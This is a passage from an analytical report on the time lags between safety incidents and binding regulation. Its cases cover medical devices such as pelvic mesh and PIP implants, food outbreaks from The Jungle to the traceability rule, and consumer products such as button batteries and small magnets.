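| Woman dies in Arizona | March 1973 | 3 years 2 months |
| Dalkon Shield deaths become public | May 1974 | 2 years |
| Senate hearing on the Dalkon Shield | 28 January 1975 | 16 months |

The enactment lag is two years, counting from national publicity as in the drug cases. This does not measure how long Congress needed to write a device law in response to the Dalkon Shield, because the Senate had passed its bill three months before the deaths became public, and its committee approved an identical bill in 1975. The scandal may have mattered more in the House. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, credits it with spurring interest in legislation, while Hutt gives more weight to the FDA's own pressure, and the timing is consistent with both accounts.

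Drug bills were also pending in Congress when the elixir and thalidomide stories broke, and both became law within nine months. The device bill had already passed one chamber but still took two years, so a pending bill doesn't guarantee a quick law.

### Forty-three years to finish the transition

The 1976 law adopted the three classes. A company with a new Class III device, the riskiest kind, had to give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for approval. Devices already on sale could stay on the market until the FDA issued a regulation calling for applications for that type. Until then, a competitor could launch a similar product by notifying the agency and showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. This route is usually called 510(k), after the section of the Act that created it.

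Congress set no deadline for ending the arrangement. Hutt, who helped draft the law, explained that earlier deadlines had failed. In 1958 Congress gave makers of existing food additives three years to win approval, then had to pass two more laws to extend the deadline.

Without a deadline, the FDA used the easier route, the 510(k) notice, as much as it could. It told Congress in 1987 that a full application took more than 1,200 staff hours to review and a 510(k) notice about 20. By then it had not called for full applications for any of the roughly 140 high-risk device types on sale in 1976. More than 80% of the Class III devices launched since the law had entered the market as equivalents of older ones.

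The FDA had also tried to move quickly and failed. One week after Ford signed the law, it published a notice declaring all existing prescription devices "restricted", which would have let it regulate their advertising and inspect manufacturers' records. Companies sued, and the courts ruled that the agency had to use notice and comment. The FDA proposed a rule in 1980 and withdrew it a year later, after President Reagan had ordered agencies to show that the benefits of new rules outweighed the costs.

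FDA's *515 Program Initiative* reports that the 510(k) system originally included more than 170 high-risk device types, 26 of which still awaited a decision in 2009. In January of that year, GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) urged the agency to finish. FDA's *515 Project Status* lists the decisions, which came out over the next decade. The FDA called for full approval of implantable pacemakers in 2012, automated external defibrillators in 2015 and two types of metal-on-metal hip joint in 2016. The pacemaker decision came 42 years after Cooper's group counted 89 deaths. The agency missed its mid-2015 target and finished in December 2019, more than 43 years after the law.

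### Pelvic mesh

Pelvic mesh entered the market through the 510(k) route. Surgeons implant it to support weakened tissue, either to treat urinary incontinence or to repair prolapse, in which pelvic organs sag into the vagina. According to Humphrey (2017), the FDA first cleared mesh for prolapse repair through the vagina in 2002, as a moderate-risk device. The agency cleared more than 150 mesh devices for pelvic conditions. According to *The mesh mess, enmeshed in controversy* (2019), the FDA decided that the first of them were substantially equivalent to older surgical meshes.

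The main dates below come from the timeline kept by the FDA, and the count starts with its first public warning.

| FDA action on mesh for vaginal prolapse repair | Date | Time since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning about serious complications | 20 October 2008 | |
| Second warning | 13 July 2011 | 2 years 9 months |
| Orders to manufacturers to study safety | 3 January 2012 | 3 years 2 months |
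| Proposal to move the mesh to Class III | 29 April 2014 | 5 years 6 months |
| Final orders moving it to Class III and requiring approval | 5 January 2016 | 7 years 3 months |
| Deadline for applications | 5 July 2018 | 9 years 9 months |
| Order to stop selling the last products | 16 April 2019 | 10 years 6 months |

The 2012 orders were the first that companies had to obey, but they only required studies and left the mesh on sale. The 2016 orders are a better end point because they changed the conditions for selling it. Counting from the second warning instead of the 2008 notice would make the lag about four and a half years. That start is defensible because the 2008 notice was aimed at doctors, and patients may not have heard of it.

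The FDA had the legal power to act faster, which it had lacked with Vioxx. The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban in 2011, after the agency had received more than 1,500 further complaints in three years. Public Citizen's *Banning sales of surgical mesh* recounts that the FDA refused in 2014 on the grounds that its concerns did not justify a ban.

Prolapse surgery without mesh can also go wrong, so complaints alone couldn't settle the matter. The FDA needed to know whether mesh did better than a repair using the patient's own tissue, and whether any advantage lasted. In February 2019 its expert panel said mesh should prove superior after three years. The companies' data did not show that, and the FDA rejected their applications two months later. The finished studies reached the agency in 2021 and 2022 and found mesh about as effective and as safe as the alternative at three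 years. The FDA stood by its decision because mesh carries extra risks, such as wearing through the vaginal wall, for no added benefit.

The 2019 order covered only this one use. Perrone reported for the Associated Press that day that it did not affect mesh for hernias or incontinence. It also came too late for women who already had the implant, and the agency advised those without symptoms to continue their routine check-ups.

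### PIP implants and the European regulation

At the end of March 2010, French regulators halted sales of breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) after finding that the company had filled them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants, and it was unclear how dangerous they were. In December 2011 the French government recommended removal as a precaution, but a British expert group soon afterwards found too little evidence to recommend it routinely.

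Devices sold in the EU need certification from a "notified body", usually a private company, rather than approval from a government agency. The European Commission proposed a stricter system in September 2012, and the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation on 5 April 2017. The enactment lag was seven years from the French halt, or a little over five from December 2011, when the story spread across Europe. PIP was only one cause. The Commission had already consulted on revising the device rules in 2008, and MedTech Dive reports that the regulation replaced a framework from the 1990s because of wider concerns about safety and poor data.

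The regulation should have applied from May 2020, but the EU delayed it during the pandemic until May 2021, more than 11 years after the scandal broke. Even then, many products certified under the old rules could stay on sale. The EU has extended this transition several times because the notified bodies could not keep up with the work, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. It now ends in 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. An amendment described in the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* also removed the date by which older stock had to leave the supply chain. The compliance lag for some devices will therefore be 17 to 19 years.

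The rules may change again before that. The Commission proposed a simpler version on 16 December 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Targeted review of European medical device regulations*, 2026). The proposal is meant to fix problems including uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the changes in December. The member states' governments must also agree.

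### What made the device cases slower

The poisoned Tylenol capsules killed people within days, and nobody doubted that cyanide was the cause. Mesh can take months or years to injure a patient, and some of the same problems occur without it. The country did not learn of the danger all at once, and the FDA spent years waiting for comparisons that would show how much of the harm the mesh caused.

Regulators also had to deal with far more companies and products. Drug makers could all buy similar seals in 1982, but no single fix would have made thousands of different devices safe. Hutt recalls that the inventory listed some 8,000 devices and that 13 trade associations wanted a say in the 1976 law. For mesh alone, the FDA sent 95 study orders to 34 manufacturers. PIP is an exception because one company committed the fraud, but the rules that followed applied to the whole European industry.

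Recalls work best for products that people can throw away. Removing an implant requires another operation, with its own risks, so an order to stop sales protects future patients but does little for those who already have the device. This may make a ban look less urgent. Regulators also face the difficult question of whether healthy patients should have the implant removed, which did not arise in the Tylenol recall.

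The drug Vioxx also caused harm slowly, in patients who might have had heart attacks anyway, and its three-year lag is closer to the device cases than to Tylenol's 37 days. The need for new statutes explains only part of the delay for devices. Congress and the EU each had to pass a large law, but the FDA took seven years to reclassify mesh even though it needed only its existing powers.

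## How long did food safety rules take after outbreaks and poisonings?

Contaminated food usually makes people ill within days, and laboratories can often match the germ in the patients to the germ in the food. In this respect, outbreaks are more like the Tylenol poisonings than the slow injuries from pelvic mesh. Even so, most American food rules came slowly. After the two 1906 laws that followed the novel *The Jungle*, every rule in the table took more than a year, and one took more than 17 years.

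| Incident and start of count | Binding rule | Enactment lag | Compliance lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Jungle*, 26 February 1906 | Meat Inspection Act, 30 June 1906 | 124 days | 7 months |
| | Pure Food and Drugs Act, 30 June 1906 | 124 days | 10 months |
| Jack in the Box, 18 January 1993 | Safe-handling labels, 28 March 1994 | 14 months | about 17 months |
| | E. coli O157:H7 illegal in ground beef, 29 September 1994 | 20 months | 20 months |
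| | Meat and poultry inspection rule, 25 July 1996 | 42 months | 5 years |
| Spinach, 14 September 2006 | Food Safety Modernization Act, 4 January 2011 | 4 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months (recall orders) |
| | Produce safety rule, 27 November 2015 | 9 years 2 months | 11 years 4 months |
| | Food tracing rule, 21 November 2022 | 16 years 2 months | 21 years 10 months, if the 2028 date holds |
| Peanut products, January 2009 | Food Safety Modernization Act, 4 January 2011 | 2 years | 2 years (recall orders) |
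| | Rule on preventing contamination in food plants, 17 September 2015 | 6 years 8 months | 7 years 8 months |
| L-tryptophan, 11 November 1989 | Manufacturing standards for supplements, 25 June 2007 | 17 years 7 months | 18 years 7 months |
| Ephedra, 10 April 1996 | Ban, 11 February 2004 | 7 years 10 months | 8 years |

Small companies often had longer to comply, so the compliance lags are for the largest ones.

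### *The Jungle* and the laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book on 26 February 1906, after a socialist newspaper had serialised it. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the immigrants who worked in Chicago's packing plants, but they reacted mainly to his descriptions of the meat. The novel's packers rub soda into sour meat to hide the smell, and sell Americans mouldy sausage that Europe has sent back. On 30 June President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act, which greatly expanded federal inspection of slaughterhouses and packing plants. The same day he signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned adulterated or falsely labelled food and medicine from interstate trade.

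*The Jungle* is hard to compare with the other cases because it was an exposé with no list of victims. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) found little evidence from the period that dressed beef or canned food was poisoning people on a large scale. Buyers had better grounds to complain of fraud, such as watered milk and lard diluted with cottonseed oil.

The food and drug bill was also much older than the book. In 1890 Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a bill against adulterated food, with strong support from corn and hog farmers, whose lard competed with the adulterated kind. A weaker version passed the Senate in 1892, but cottonseed producers blocked it in the House. Makers of two rival kinds of baking powder fought over the wording of later bills, as did distillers of straight whiskey and companies that sold blends. Patent-medicine firms resisted any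 federal control of their remedies, and newspapers that depended on their advertising supported them. Some national companies wanted a federal law. A Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that a firm needed a lawyer for each state to keep up with the different laws. Drug companies faced a similar problem in 1982.

Law and Libecap tested whether scandal broke this deadlock by comparing two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32% of the senators in their data voted to take up a bill very similar to the eventual law. On 21 February 1906, 71% voted for the law itself. Between the votes, Collier's magazine published a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Law and Libecap related each senator's vote to the industries and reform groups in his state. In 1903, senators from states that made patent medicines or blended whiskey were less likely to vote yes, and the local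 strength of the temperance movement made no clear difference. By 1906, the two industries no longer had a clear effect, but the temperance movement did. Senators from straight-whiskey states favoured regulation both times. Law and Libecap conclude that trade interests shaped and delayed the law, and that journalism influenced when it passed.

That is probably right, but the statistics support it less strongly than they seem to. An effect that is significant in one year and not in another has not necessarily changed. The estimate for patent medicines went from −0.73 to −0.20, and the one for temperance went from 1.30 to 3.87. If the two years' estimates are independent, each change is only about one and a half times its standard error. The 1903 vote also came at the very end of that Congress, when a senator might have refused to take up any long bill.

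The Senate passed the food and drug bill five days before *The Jungle* came out as a book, so the book can't explain that vote. The serial had already appeared, but the *Collier's* articles had a much larger audience. The food and drug law took nearly nine months, counting from the first of those articles in October 1905. The book mattered more in the House, which passed the bill in June, and it was the direct cause of the meat law. Senator Albert Beveridge introduced the meat bill in May, after Roosevelt had sent his own investigators to Chicago.

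The meat law's 124 days are more impressive because no bill had been waiting for years. But Congress was extending an existing system. An 1891 law had set up federal inspection of cattle and hogs, with the support of the large packers, who wanted to sell abroad. In 1906 the packers needed to win back their customers, and Congress agreed that the government would pay for the inspectors.

The food and drug law was harder to enforce. A 1912 amendment required the government to prove that a seller of false cures intended fraud, and patent medicines, which had caused much of the outrage, were not effectively controlled. Under this law, the FDA could bring only a labelling charge against Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

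### Jack in the Box

E. coli O157:H7 is a strain of a common gut bacterium that can cause kidney failure, especially in small children. In January 1993, health officials in Washington State traced a cluster of sick children to undercooked hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box, and a recall of the patties began on 18 January. Four children died. *Reflecting on 25 Years of PR/HACCP*, which Connolly wrote for the Agriculture Department's inspection service, FSIS, says over 700 people fell ill, while other accounts give 623.

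Scientists had known about the strain since 1982, when hamburgers from another chain made people ill in Oregon and Michigan. Sources often report 22 outbreaks and 35 deaths before Jack in the Box, though the death count is doubtful. A later review by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 40 deaths in reported American outbreaks from 1982 to 2002. If 35 of them had come before 1993, the four Jack in the Box deaths would leave only one for the following nine years, but an outbreak at a New York county fair killed two people in 1999. The 35 may include deaths abroad, such as those in an Ontario nursing home in 1985. A decade of outbreaks had brought no rule against the bacterium in meat, and inspectors still judged carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect it.

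The Agriculture Department's first and quickest attempt at a new rule came in August 1993, when it issued an interim rule requiring safe-handling labels on raw meat and poultry. It cited good cause to skip advance comments, but trade associations sued, and in October a federal judge in Texas found no good cause and blocked the rule. The department then went through notice and comment and published the final rule in March 1994. Without the judge's ruling, the enactment lag would have been seven months instead of 14.

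The ban on the bacterium needed no new legal text. On 29 September 1994 Michael Taylor, the new head of FSIS, told a meat industry convention that the agency considered raw ground beef containing the bacterium "adulterated" under the meat inspection law, which made it illegal to sell. Food Safety News' *Looking Back* reports that Taylor had learned that inspectors already removed contaminated ground beef when they found it, and asked why the agency did not back them with its legal powers. It says the agency's lawyers and scientists took some weeks to decide that it could.

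So most of the 20 months passed before anyone in charge asked that question. Mike Espy, the agriculture secretary, didn't interview Taylor for the job until the spring of 1994, and the White House personnel office then took months to clear the appointment. The legal step was still a real change, because in 1974 an appeals court had let the department leave salmonella on raw meat for cooks to kill with heat.

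The industry also sued over this ban, which the department had, unusually, imposed through a speech. It argued that the department lacked the authority and that its testing programme was arbitrary and too expensive. According to Food Safety News' *Policy Changes in the Wake of the Jack in the Box*, a federal court in Texas found a rational basis for treating this strain differently from other germs because of how most Americans cook their hamburgers. FSIS extended the ban to six other dangerous strains in 2012, 18 years after the first.

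The wider inspection rule took 42 months, although the agency had a plan for it before the outbreak. The rule required every meat and poultry plant to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method in which the plant identifies where contamination is likely, then controls and monitors those steps. According to *The outbreak that changed meat and poultry inspection systems worldwide* (Murano, Cross and Riggs, 2018), FSIS had drawn up a "War on Pathogens" plan during 1992 and was ready to send it to President George H. W. Bush in November, when he lost the election. Cross ran the agency at the time, so this is partly his own story, but Connolly also writes that the work had started years before the outbreak.

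When Cross briefed Espy on the plan, Espy asked how many plants already used HACCP on raw products and was told no more than 300 out of over 7,000. The department decided to make HACCP compulsory in May 1993, four months after the outbreak. Cross knew that neither the department nor the industry was ready, and few people had any training in the method. The department took 21 months to propose a rule and another 17 to finish it. The largest plants had until January 1998 to comply, and the smallest until January 2000.

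So the earlier plan probably saved time on the decision, but most of the lag came afterwards. FSIS could act faster once the system was in place. In the summer of 2002, an outbreak led to the recall of 19 million pounds of ground beef from a ConAgra plant in Colorado. Murano and colleagues write that many plants had not counted E. coli O157:H7 as a likely hazard in their safety plans. By October, about three months after the recall, FSIS had ordered beef plants to reassess those plans.

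### Spinach, peanuts and seven missed deadlines

On 14 September 2006 the FDA, which regulates most food other than meat, warned Americans not to eat bagged fresh spinach, which was spreading the same strain of E. coli. About 200 people fell ill and at least three died. In January 2009 investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanut butter and paste went into thousands of products made by other companies. More than 700 people fell ill, and the outbreak may have contributed to nine deaths.

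The FDA could then ask a company to recall contaminated food but could not order it to, and for many foods it acted only after people were ill. The Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA), which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011, let the agency order recalls and required it to write rules to prevent contamination. The peanut outbreak probably explains the timing better than the spinach outbreak does. The House passed its bill in July 2009, six months after the peanut recalls began and almost three years after the spinach warning. The Senate passed its own bill in November 2010 but had to vote again because the bill raised revenue, and the Constitution requires such bills to start in the House.

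Apart from the recall power, the Act put few new duties on food companies until the FDA wrote the rules. Congress set deadlines for regulations in seven areas, and the FDA missed them all. Two advocacy groups, the Center for Food Safety and the Center for Environmental Health, sued the agency on 29 August 2012.

The FDA argued that it was working hard on novel and complicated rules with a limited number of specialists, and that the court should ask whether its timetable was reasonable. In April 2013 a federal judge ruled in *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* that the agency had broken the law, because a court cannot weigh reasons for delay when Congress has set a date (Hamilton, 2013). Some of the delay was outside the FDA's control. It had sent its first draft proposals to the White House budget office in November and December 2011, but the first of them was not published until January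 2013, after the lawsuit was filed.

In February 2014, the two sides settled on new dates, which Carvajal (2014) lists in *New Schedule Set for Issuance of FSMA Rules*. Carvajal counts seven rules because the rules for human and animal food are separate.

| Rule | Deadline in the 2011 law | Deadline in the settlement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing contamination of human food | 4 July 2012 | 30 August 2015 | 38 months |
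| Preventing contamination of animal food | 4 July 2012 | 30 August 2015 | 38 months |
| Checks on foreign suppliers | 4 January 2012 | 31 October 2015 | 46 months |
| Growing and harvesting of produce | proposal by 4 January 2012 | 31 October 2015 | not comparable |
| Outside auditors | 4 July 2012 | 31 October 2015 | 40 months |
| Clean transport | 4 July 2012 | 31 March 2016 | 45 months |
| Deliberate contamination | 4 July 2012 | 31 May 2016 | 47 months |

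The FDA had published all seven rules by the end of May 2016, less than five and a half years after the Act. It took 43 years to deal with the old high-risk medical devices, for which Congress had set no date. The two jobs differ in size, so the comparison proves little by itself, but the food deadlines gave outsiders grounds to sue.

The largest farms did not have to follow most of the produce rule until January 2018, more than 11 years after the spinach outbreak. The FDA postponed the requirements for irrigation water, a possible source of the 2006 contamination, and issued a rewritten version in 2024. Large farms had to follow that version from April 2025.

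### The food tracing rule

FSMA also ordered a rule to help investigators trace contaminated food to its source, which took the FDA longer than any of the other seven. Companies previously had to record only where a food had come from and where it went next, and farms and restaurants did not have to keep even those records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) sets out the history. Congress wanted a list of high-risk foods within one year and a proposed rule within two, by January 2013. The FDA had trials carried out in 2011 and 2012 and reported on them to Congress in 2016. The same two groups sued again in 2018, and the settlement set new deadlines. The FDA proposed the rule in September 2020 and published the final version on 21 November 2022.

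The rule covers leafy greens, soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters and some other foods. Whoever first packs the food gives each batch a lot code. Companies that handle the food afterwards must keep a record of the code and hand over their records within 24 hours if the FDA asks. The agency estimated that the rule would apply to more than 323,000 American businesses.

Companies were supposed to comply with the traceability rule by 20 January 2026. In March 2025, after complaints that suppliers and shops could not exchange accurate data in time, the FDA announced that it meant to extend the deadline by 30 months. According to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, the agency proposed the extension, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before the new date, 20 July 2028. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning,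 writes that the FDA had already moved the date by regulation (Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*), but the FDA's page mentions only a proposal. In practice, the deadline is therefore July 2028, and it depends mainly on a clause in a spending law. The current stopgap funding expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress has to decide whether to carry the clause forward.

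Marler is more worried about another part of that clause, which directs the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in the lot-code requirement. He argues that the lot code is what speeds up an investigation and that the rest is paperwork. He has an interest in the matter, but the FDA maintains that the rule's full benefit depends on everyone complying.

An outbreak in the summer of 2026 showed that a new incident can do little to speed up a delayed rule. Iceberg lettuce infected customers of the Taco Bell restaurant chain and others with Cyclospora, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. Marler, whose firm represents many of the victims, says more than 20,000 people fell ill. *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (Beach, 2026) quotes a letter from the Safe Food Coalition, a consumer alliance, that puts the number at nearly 30,000, with two deaths. It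 was the largest Cyclospora outbreak on record in the United States, and health authorities declared it over on 11 September, according to *US Declares End of Largest Recorded Cyclosporiasis Outbreak* (Claims Journal, 2026).

The coalition's letter asked congressional leaders to lift the delay, but they had not done so by early December. In October, Marler (2026) complained in *Put Me Out of the Lettuce Business. Please* that Congress had responded to the outbreak with letters and no hearing. Meanwhile, the FDA planned to exempt more businesses from the rule. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the new exemption would cover restaurants and other small food businesses with yearly revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. A few months is too short to conclude that the outbreak will have no effect, so for now it is a censored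 case.

### L-tryptophan and a law that loosened control

American law treats vitamin pills and herbal capsules as a kind of food, so companies can sell most of them without FDA approval. In autumn 1989, doctors in New Mexico noticed patients with severe muscle pain and very high counts of one type of white blood cell. All had taken L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people bought as a sleep aid. The FDA warned the public on 11 November and within a week asked for a recall. The illness affected more than 1,500 people and killed at least 37. Investigators traced most cases to a single Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, which had changed its production process.

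The FDA also told its staff to stop imports, which kept most L-tryptophan off the market for years. That instruction bound the agency's inspectors but gave manufacturers no new safety duties, so it doesn't count as a binding rule. The FDA began seeking such a rule to control supplements more tightly, and in June 1993 it published a notice that raised the possibility of regulating amino acids as drugs and limiting the strength of vitamins.

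Supplement companies and health-food shops told customers that the government was about to take their vitamins away. Shops draped products in black cloth for a day, and customers sent Congress large numbers of letters. On 25 October 1994, less than five years after the L-tryptophan warning, President Clinton signed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. It confirmed that supplements were food, exempted their ingredients from the approval that food additives need, and allowed makers to claim effects on the body's "structure or function" without first proving them to the FDA. To ban a supplement as unsafe, the agency had to show that the product posed a significant or unreasonable risk.

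The deaths contributed to this law, but the industry might have won new legislation without them, because it was also fighting a 1990 food-labelling law that threatened its health claims. The deaths had encouraged the FDA to seek more control, and the industry campaigned against the agency's plans. Companies could also blame one careless manufacturer, which weakened the case for restricting everyone's vitamins. A forecaster who assumes that a deadly incident can only tighten the rules or leave them unchanged would miss cases like this one, where the rules were loosened.

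The 1994 law let the FDA set manufacturing standards for supplements, the measure most relevant to what had gone wrong at Showa Denko. The agency issued them on 25 June 2007, giving the largest companies one year to comply and the smallest three.

### Ephedra

Ephedra is a plant that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it for weight loss and energy, and some marketed it as a legal alternative to street drugs. Reports of heart attacks, strokes and seizures reached the FDA through the 1990s. On 10 April 1996, soon after a 20-year-old student died on a spring-break trip to Florida, the agency warned the public against the products sold as street-drug alternatives.

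In June 1997 the FDA proposed limiting the dose of ephedra and banning its long-term use. GAO reported in 1999 that the agency had based its dose limit on only 13 reports of harm, and the FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000. As with pelvic mesh, complaints alone could not establish the risk, and the 1994 law required the FDA to prove it. Companies did not have to pass on the complaints they received. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the agency that it knew of no harm to its customers, but in 2002 it handed over more than 13,000 complaints.

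Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, collapsed during spring training and died on 17 February 2003, and the medical examiner named ephedra as a factor. Illinois banned ephedra that May, and New York and California followed. The FDA published its national ban on 11 February 2004, and sales had to stop on 12 April. The enactment lag is 359 days from Bechler's death, but almost eight years from the public warning. The 359 days mostly measure how quickly the FDA could finish the rulemaking it had started in 1997, once it had much more evidence and a famous victim.

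A manufacturer challenged the ban in court, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA had not proved low doses dangerous. An appeals court restored the full ban in August 2006. That December, Congress passed a law requiring supplement makers to report serious harm to the FDA within 15 business days. The requirement took effect a year later.

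## How long did consumer product rules take after injuries and deaths?

For toys, batteries, magnets and power tools, the lag depended mostly on whether Congress stepped in. Congress passed laws on lead in toys and on button batteries 14 and 20 months, respectively, after the starting dates used here. It left small magnets and table saws to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The commission took almost three years to write a magnet rule. A court struck it down two years later, and the commission needed almost six more years to replace it. There is still no table saw rule, more than 23 years after inventors asked for one.

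| Product | Count starts | Binding rule | Enactment lag | Compliance lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in toys | 13 June 2007, first large recall | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 14 August 2008 | 14 months | 20 months |
| Button batteries | 17 December 2020, death of Reese Hamsmith | Reese's Law, 16 August 2022 | 20 months | 26 months |
| | | Product standard, 21 September 2023 | 33 months | 34 months |
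| Small magnets | 10 November 2011, national warning | First rule, 3 October 2014 | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 5 months |
| | | Second rule, 21 September 2022 | 10 years 10 months | 10 years 11 months |
| Table saws | 15 April 2003, petition | None | more than 23 years so far | |

Two of these starting points are less precise than those in the earlier cases. Reese Hamsmith's death was probably not national news the day she died, so the true lag for batteries is a little shorter. No single accident made table saws a national story, so that count starts when the inventors petitioned the commission.

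### Why the commission is slow

Congress created the commission in 1972 and in 1981 made it harder for the commission to issue rules. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a customs-law website, the 1981 law replaced the procedure for developing standards with provisions on relying on voluntary safety standards, which industry bodies write and companies are not required to follow. Under the current text, published by govinfo, the commission must end its rulemaking if a voluntary standard submitted to it is likely to reduce the risk enough and most companies are likely to comply.

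If the commission goes ahead, it must make the findings listed in the Tenth Circuit's *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016). It must determine how serious the risk is, how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their cost and availability. Then it must conclude that the rule is reasonably necessary, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be adequate. The FDA did not have to make these findings for its Tylenol packaging rule, which took 37 days.

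A court can overturn the rule if "substantial evidence" does not support the findings. In 1983 an appeals court rejected the commission's ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had predicted an added cancer risk of up to 51 in a million, and the judges held that an "up to" figure gave them no basis for review.

### Lead in toys

The toys that caused the 2007 scandal were already illegal, because the commission had banned toys with paint containing more than 0.06% lead since 1978. On 13 June 2007 the importer RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends trains and accessories, made in China, because some of the paint contained lead. In August Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys for the same reason.

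The Fisher-Price recall notice reported no injuries, but this is weak evidence that no child was harmed, because lead does its damage slowly and often without obvious symptoms. The best-known death had occurred a year earlier, when a four-year-old in Minneapolis swallowed a charm that came free with a pair of Reebok shoes and was made almost entirely of lead.

Congress acted with little opposition. The House passed its bill 407 to 0 in December 2007, and President George W. Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 14 August 2008. Because the old limit had not been enforced for many imports, much of the Act dealt with enforcement. It required independent laboratory testing of children's products and raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from under $2 million to $15 million.

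The Act itself also set lead limits for every accessible part of a children's product, whatever the material. The first took effect in February 2009, and stricter ones followed that August and in August 2011. Congress also turned a voluntary toy standard from ASTM, an industry standards body, into law, although a good voluntary standard ordinarily gives the commission a reason not to regulate.

None of these requirements depended on the commission's usual cost and benefit findings. Congress gave it a similar shortcut for cribs and other infant products, telling it to make the voluntary standards binding, or adopt stricter ones, through ordinary notice and comment. The commission used this power in December 2010 to ban cribs with sides that slide down, which had trapped and suffocated babies.

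But the findings can reveal flaws in a rule. The lead limits also covered old library books and children's motorbikes, whose metal parts contain lead. The commission postponed much of the testing requirement until the end of 2011, and in August 2011 Congress exempted ordinary books and off-road vehicles from the lead limits. An analysis of costs would probably have caught both problems before companies had to comply, but it would also have delayed the protection.

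### Button batteries

Button batteries are coin-shaped cells that power remote controls, key fobs and musical greeting cards. If one sticks in a child's oesophagus, its current sets off a chemical reaction that can burn through the tissue in about two hours. Reese Hamsmith, an 18-month-old from Texas, swallowed one from a remote control and died on 17 December 2020, after weeks of treatment. The commission knew of 27 deaths between 2011 and 2021 from batteries swallowed or inserted in the body, and estimated that emergency departments had treated 54,300 injuries.

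The hazard was therefore familiar, and a voluntary standard for battery compartments had existed since 2015. Reese's mother, Trista Hamsmith, campaigned for a law, and President Biden signed Reese's Law on 16 August 2022. Its requirement for child-resistant packaging of the batteries themselves needed no further rule and applied from February 2023. For products that contain the batteries, Congress gave the commission one year to issue a standard.

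The commission proposed its own version in February 2023 (CPSC, *Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries*, 2023). Meanwhile UL, a testing and standards organisation, revised its voluntary standard and approved the new edition on 30 August. Nine days later the commissioners voted 4–0 to make that edition mandatory (CPSC, 2023). Among other things, it requires that battery compartments open only with a tool or two simultaneous hand movements.

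The rule came out on 21 September 2023, five weeks after the deadline. It took effect on 23 October for products manufactured or imported after that date, according to Shooting Wire, a newsletter for the shooting industry. The commission then held off enforcing it until March 2024.

Reese's Law required a standard that would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk to children aged six and under. The commission did not have to show that the benefits justified the costs, or that one identifiable type of product had hurt children. Its work still included public comments and negotiations over the text, but it finished in 13 months. The same agency took longer on the magnet rule, which required the full set of findings.

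### The magnet rule that a court struck down

The magnets are shiny balls about five millimetres across. Sellers began marketing them in large numbers around 2009, usually as desk toys in sets of 100 or more. Two swallowed magnets can pull together through the walls of the intestine and cut off the blood supply to the tissue between them. The symptoms resemble a stomach virus, so doctors may not recognise the danger in time. Older children swallow them too, sometimes while using them as fake tongue or lip piercings.

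The commission first enforced the toy standard that Congress had just made binding. It forbids small, strong magnets in toys for children under 14, and the magnets in these sets were typically about ten times the strength limit. Companies could avoid the standard by selling the sets to adults. In November 2011 the commission issued a national warning, and in May 2012 it ordered the 13 leading sellers to report what they knew about the hazard. By July ten of them had agreed to stop importing and selling the sets.

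Those agreements don't count as a binding rule, but they cut sales quickly. People bought about 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012, and fewer than 25,000 a year afterwards.

In September 2012, the commission proposed a rule that would apply the toy limits to magnet sets for all ages. It published the final version on 3 October 2014. Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company and by then the only importer left, asked the federal appeals court for its region, the Tenth Circuit, to strike the rule down. The court suspended the rule on 1 April 2015, the day it was due to take effect, but soon lifted the suspension, according to the law firm Mintz's *Tenth Circuit Lifts Stay on CPSC's Magnets Rule* (2015).

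On 22 November 2016 the court threw out the rule in a divided ruling. The commission had estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, based on emergency-room reports from January 2009 to June 2012. The court estimated that injuries had since dropped by about 100 emergency visits a year, and the commission had not explained why it ignored the drop. The commission's success in getting the sets off the market had therefore weakened its case for the rule.

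The judges also objected that only nine of the 86 hospital reports behind the estimate definitely involved magnet sets, while the other 77 "possibly" did. Finally, the commission had not considered what teachers and researchers would lose, although many had written in to say they used the magnets to explain physics, biology or geometry.

The figures for the next few years support the commission's view that the rule had had some effect. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) estimates how many people emergency departments treated each year for swallowing any type of magnet the rule might cover.

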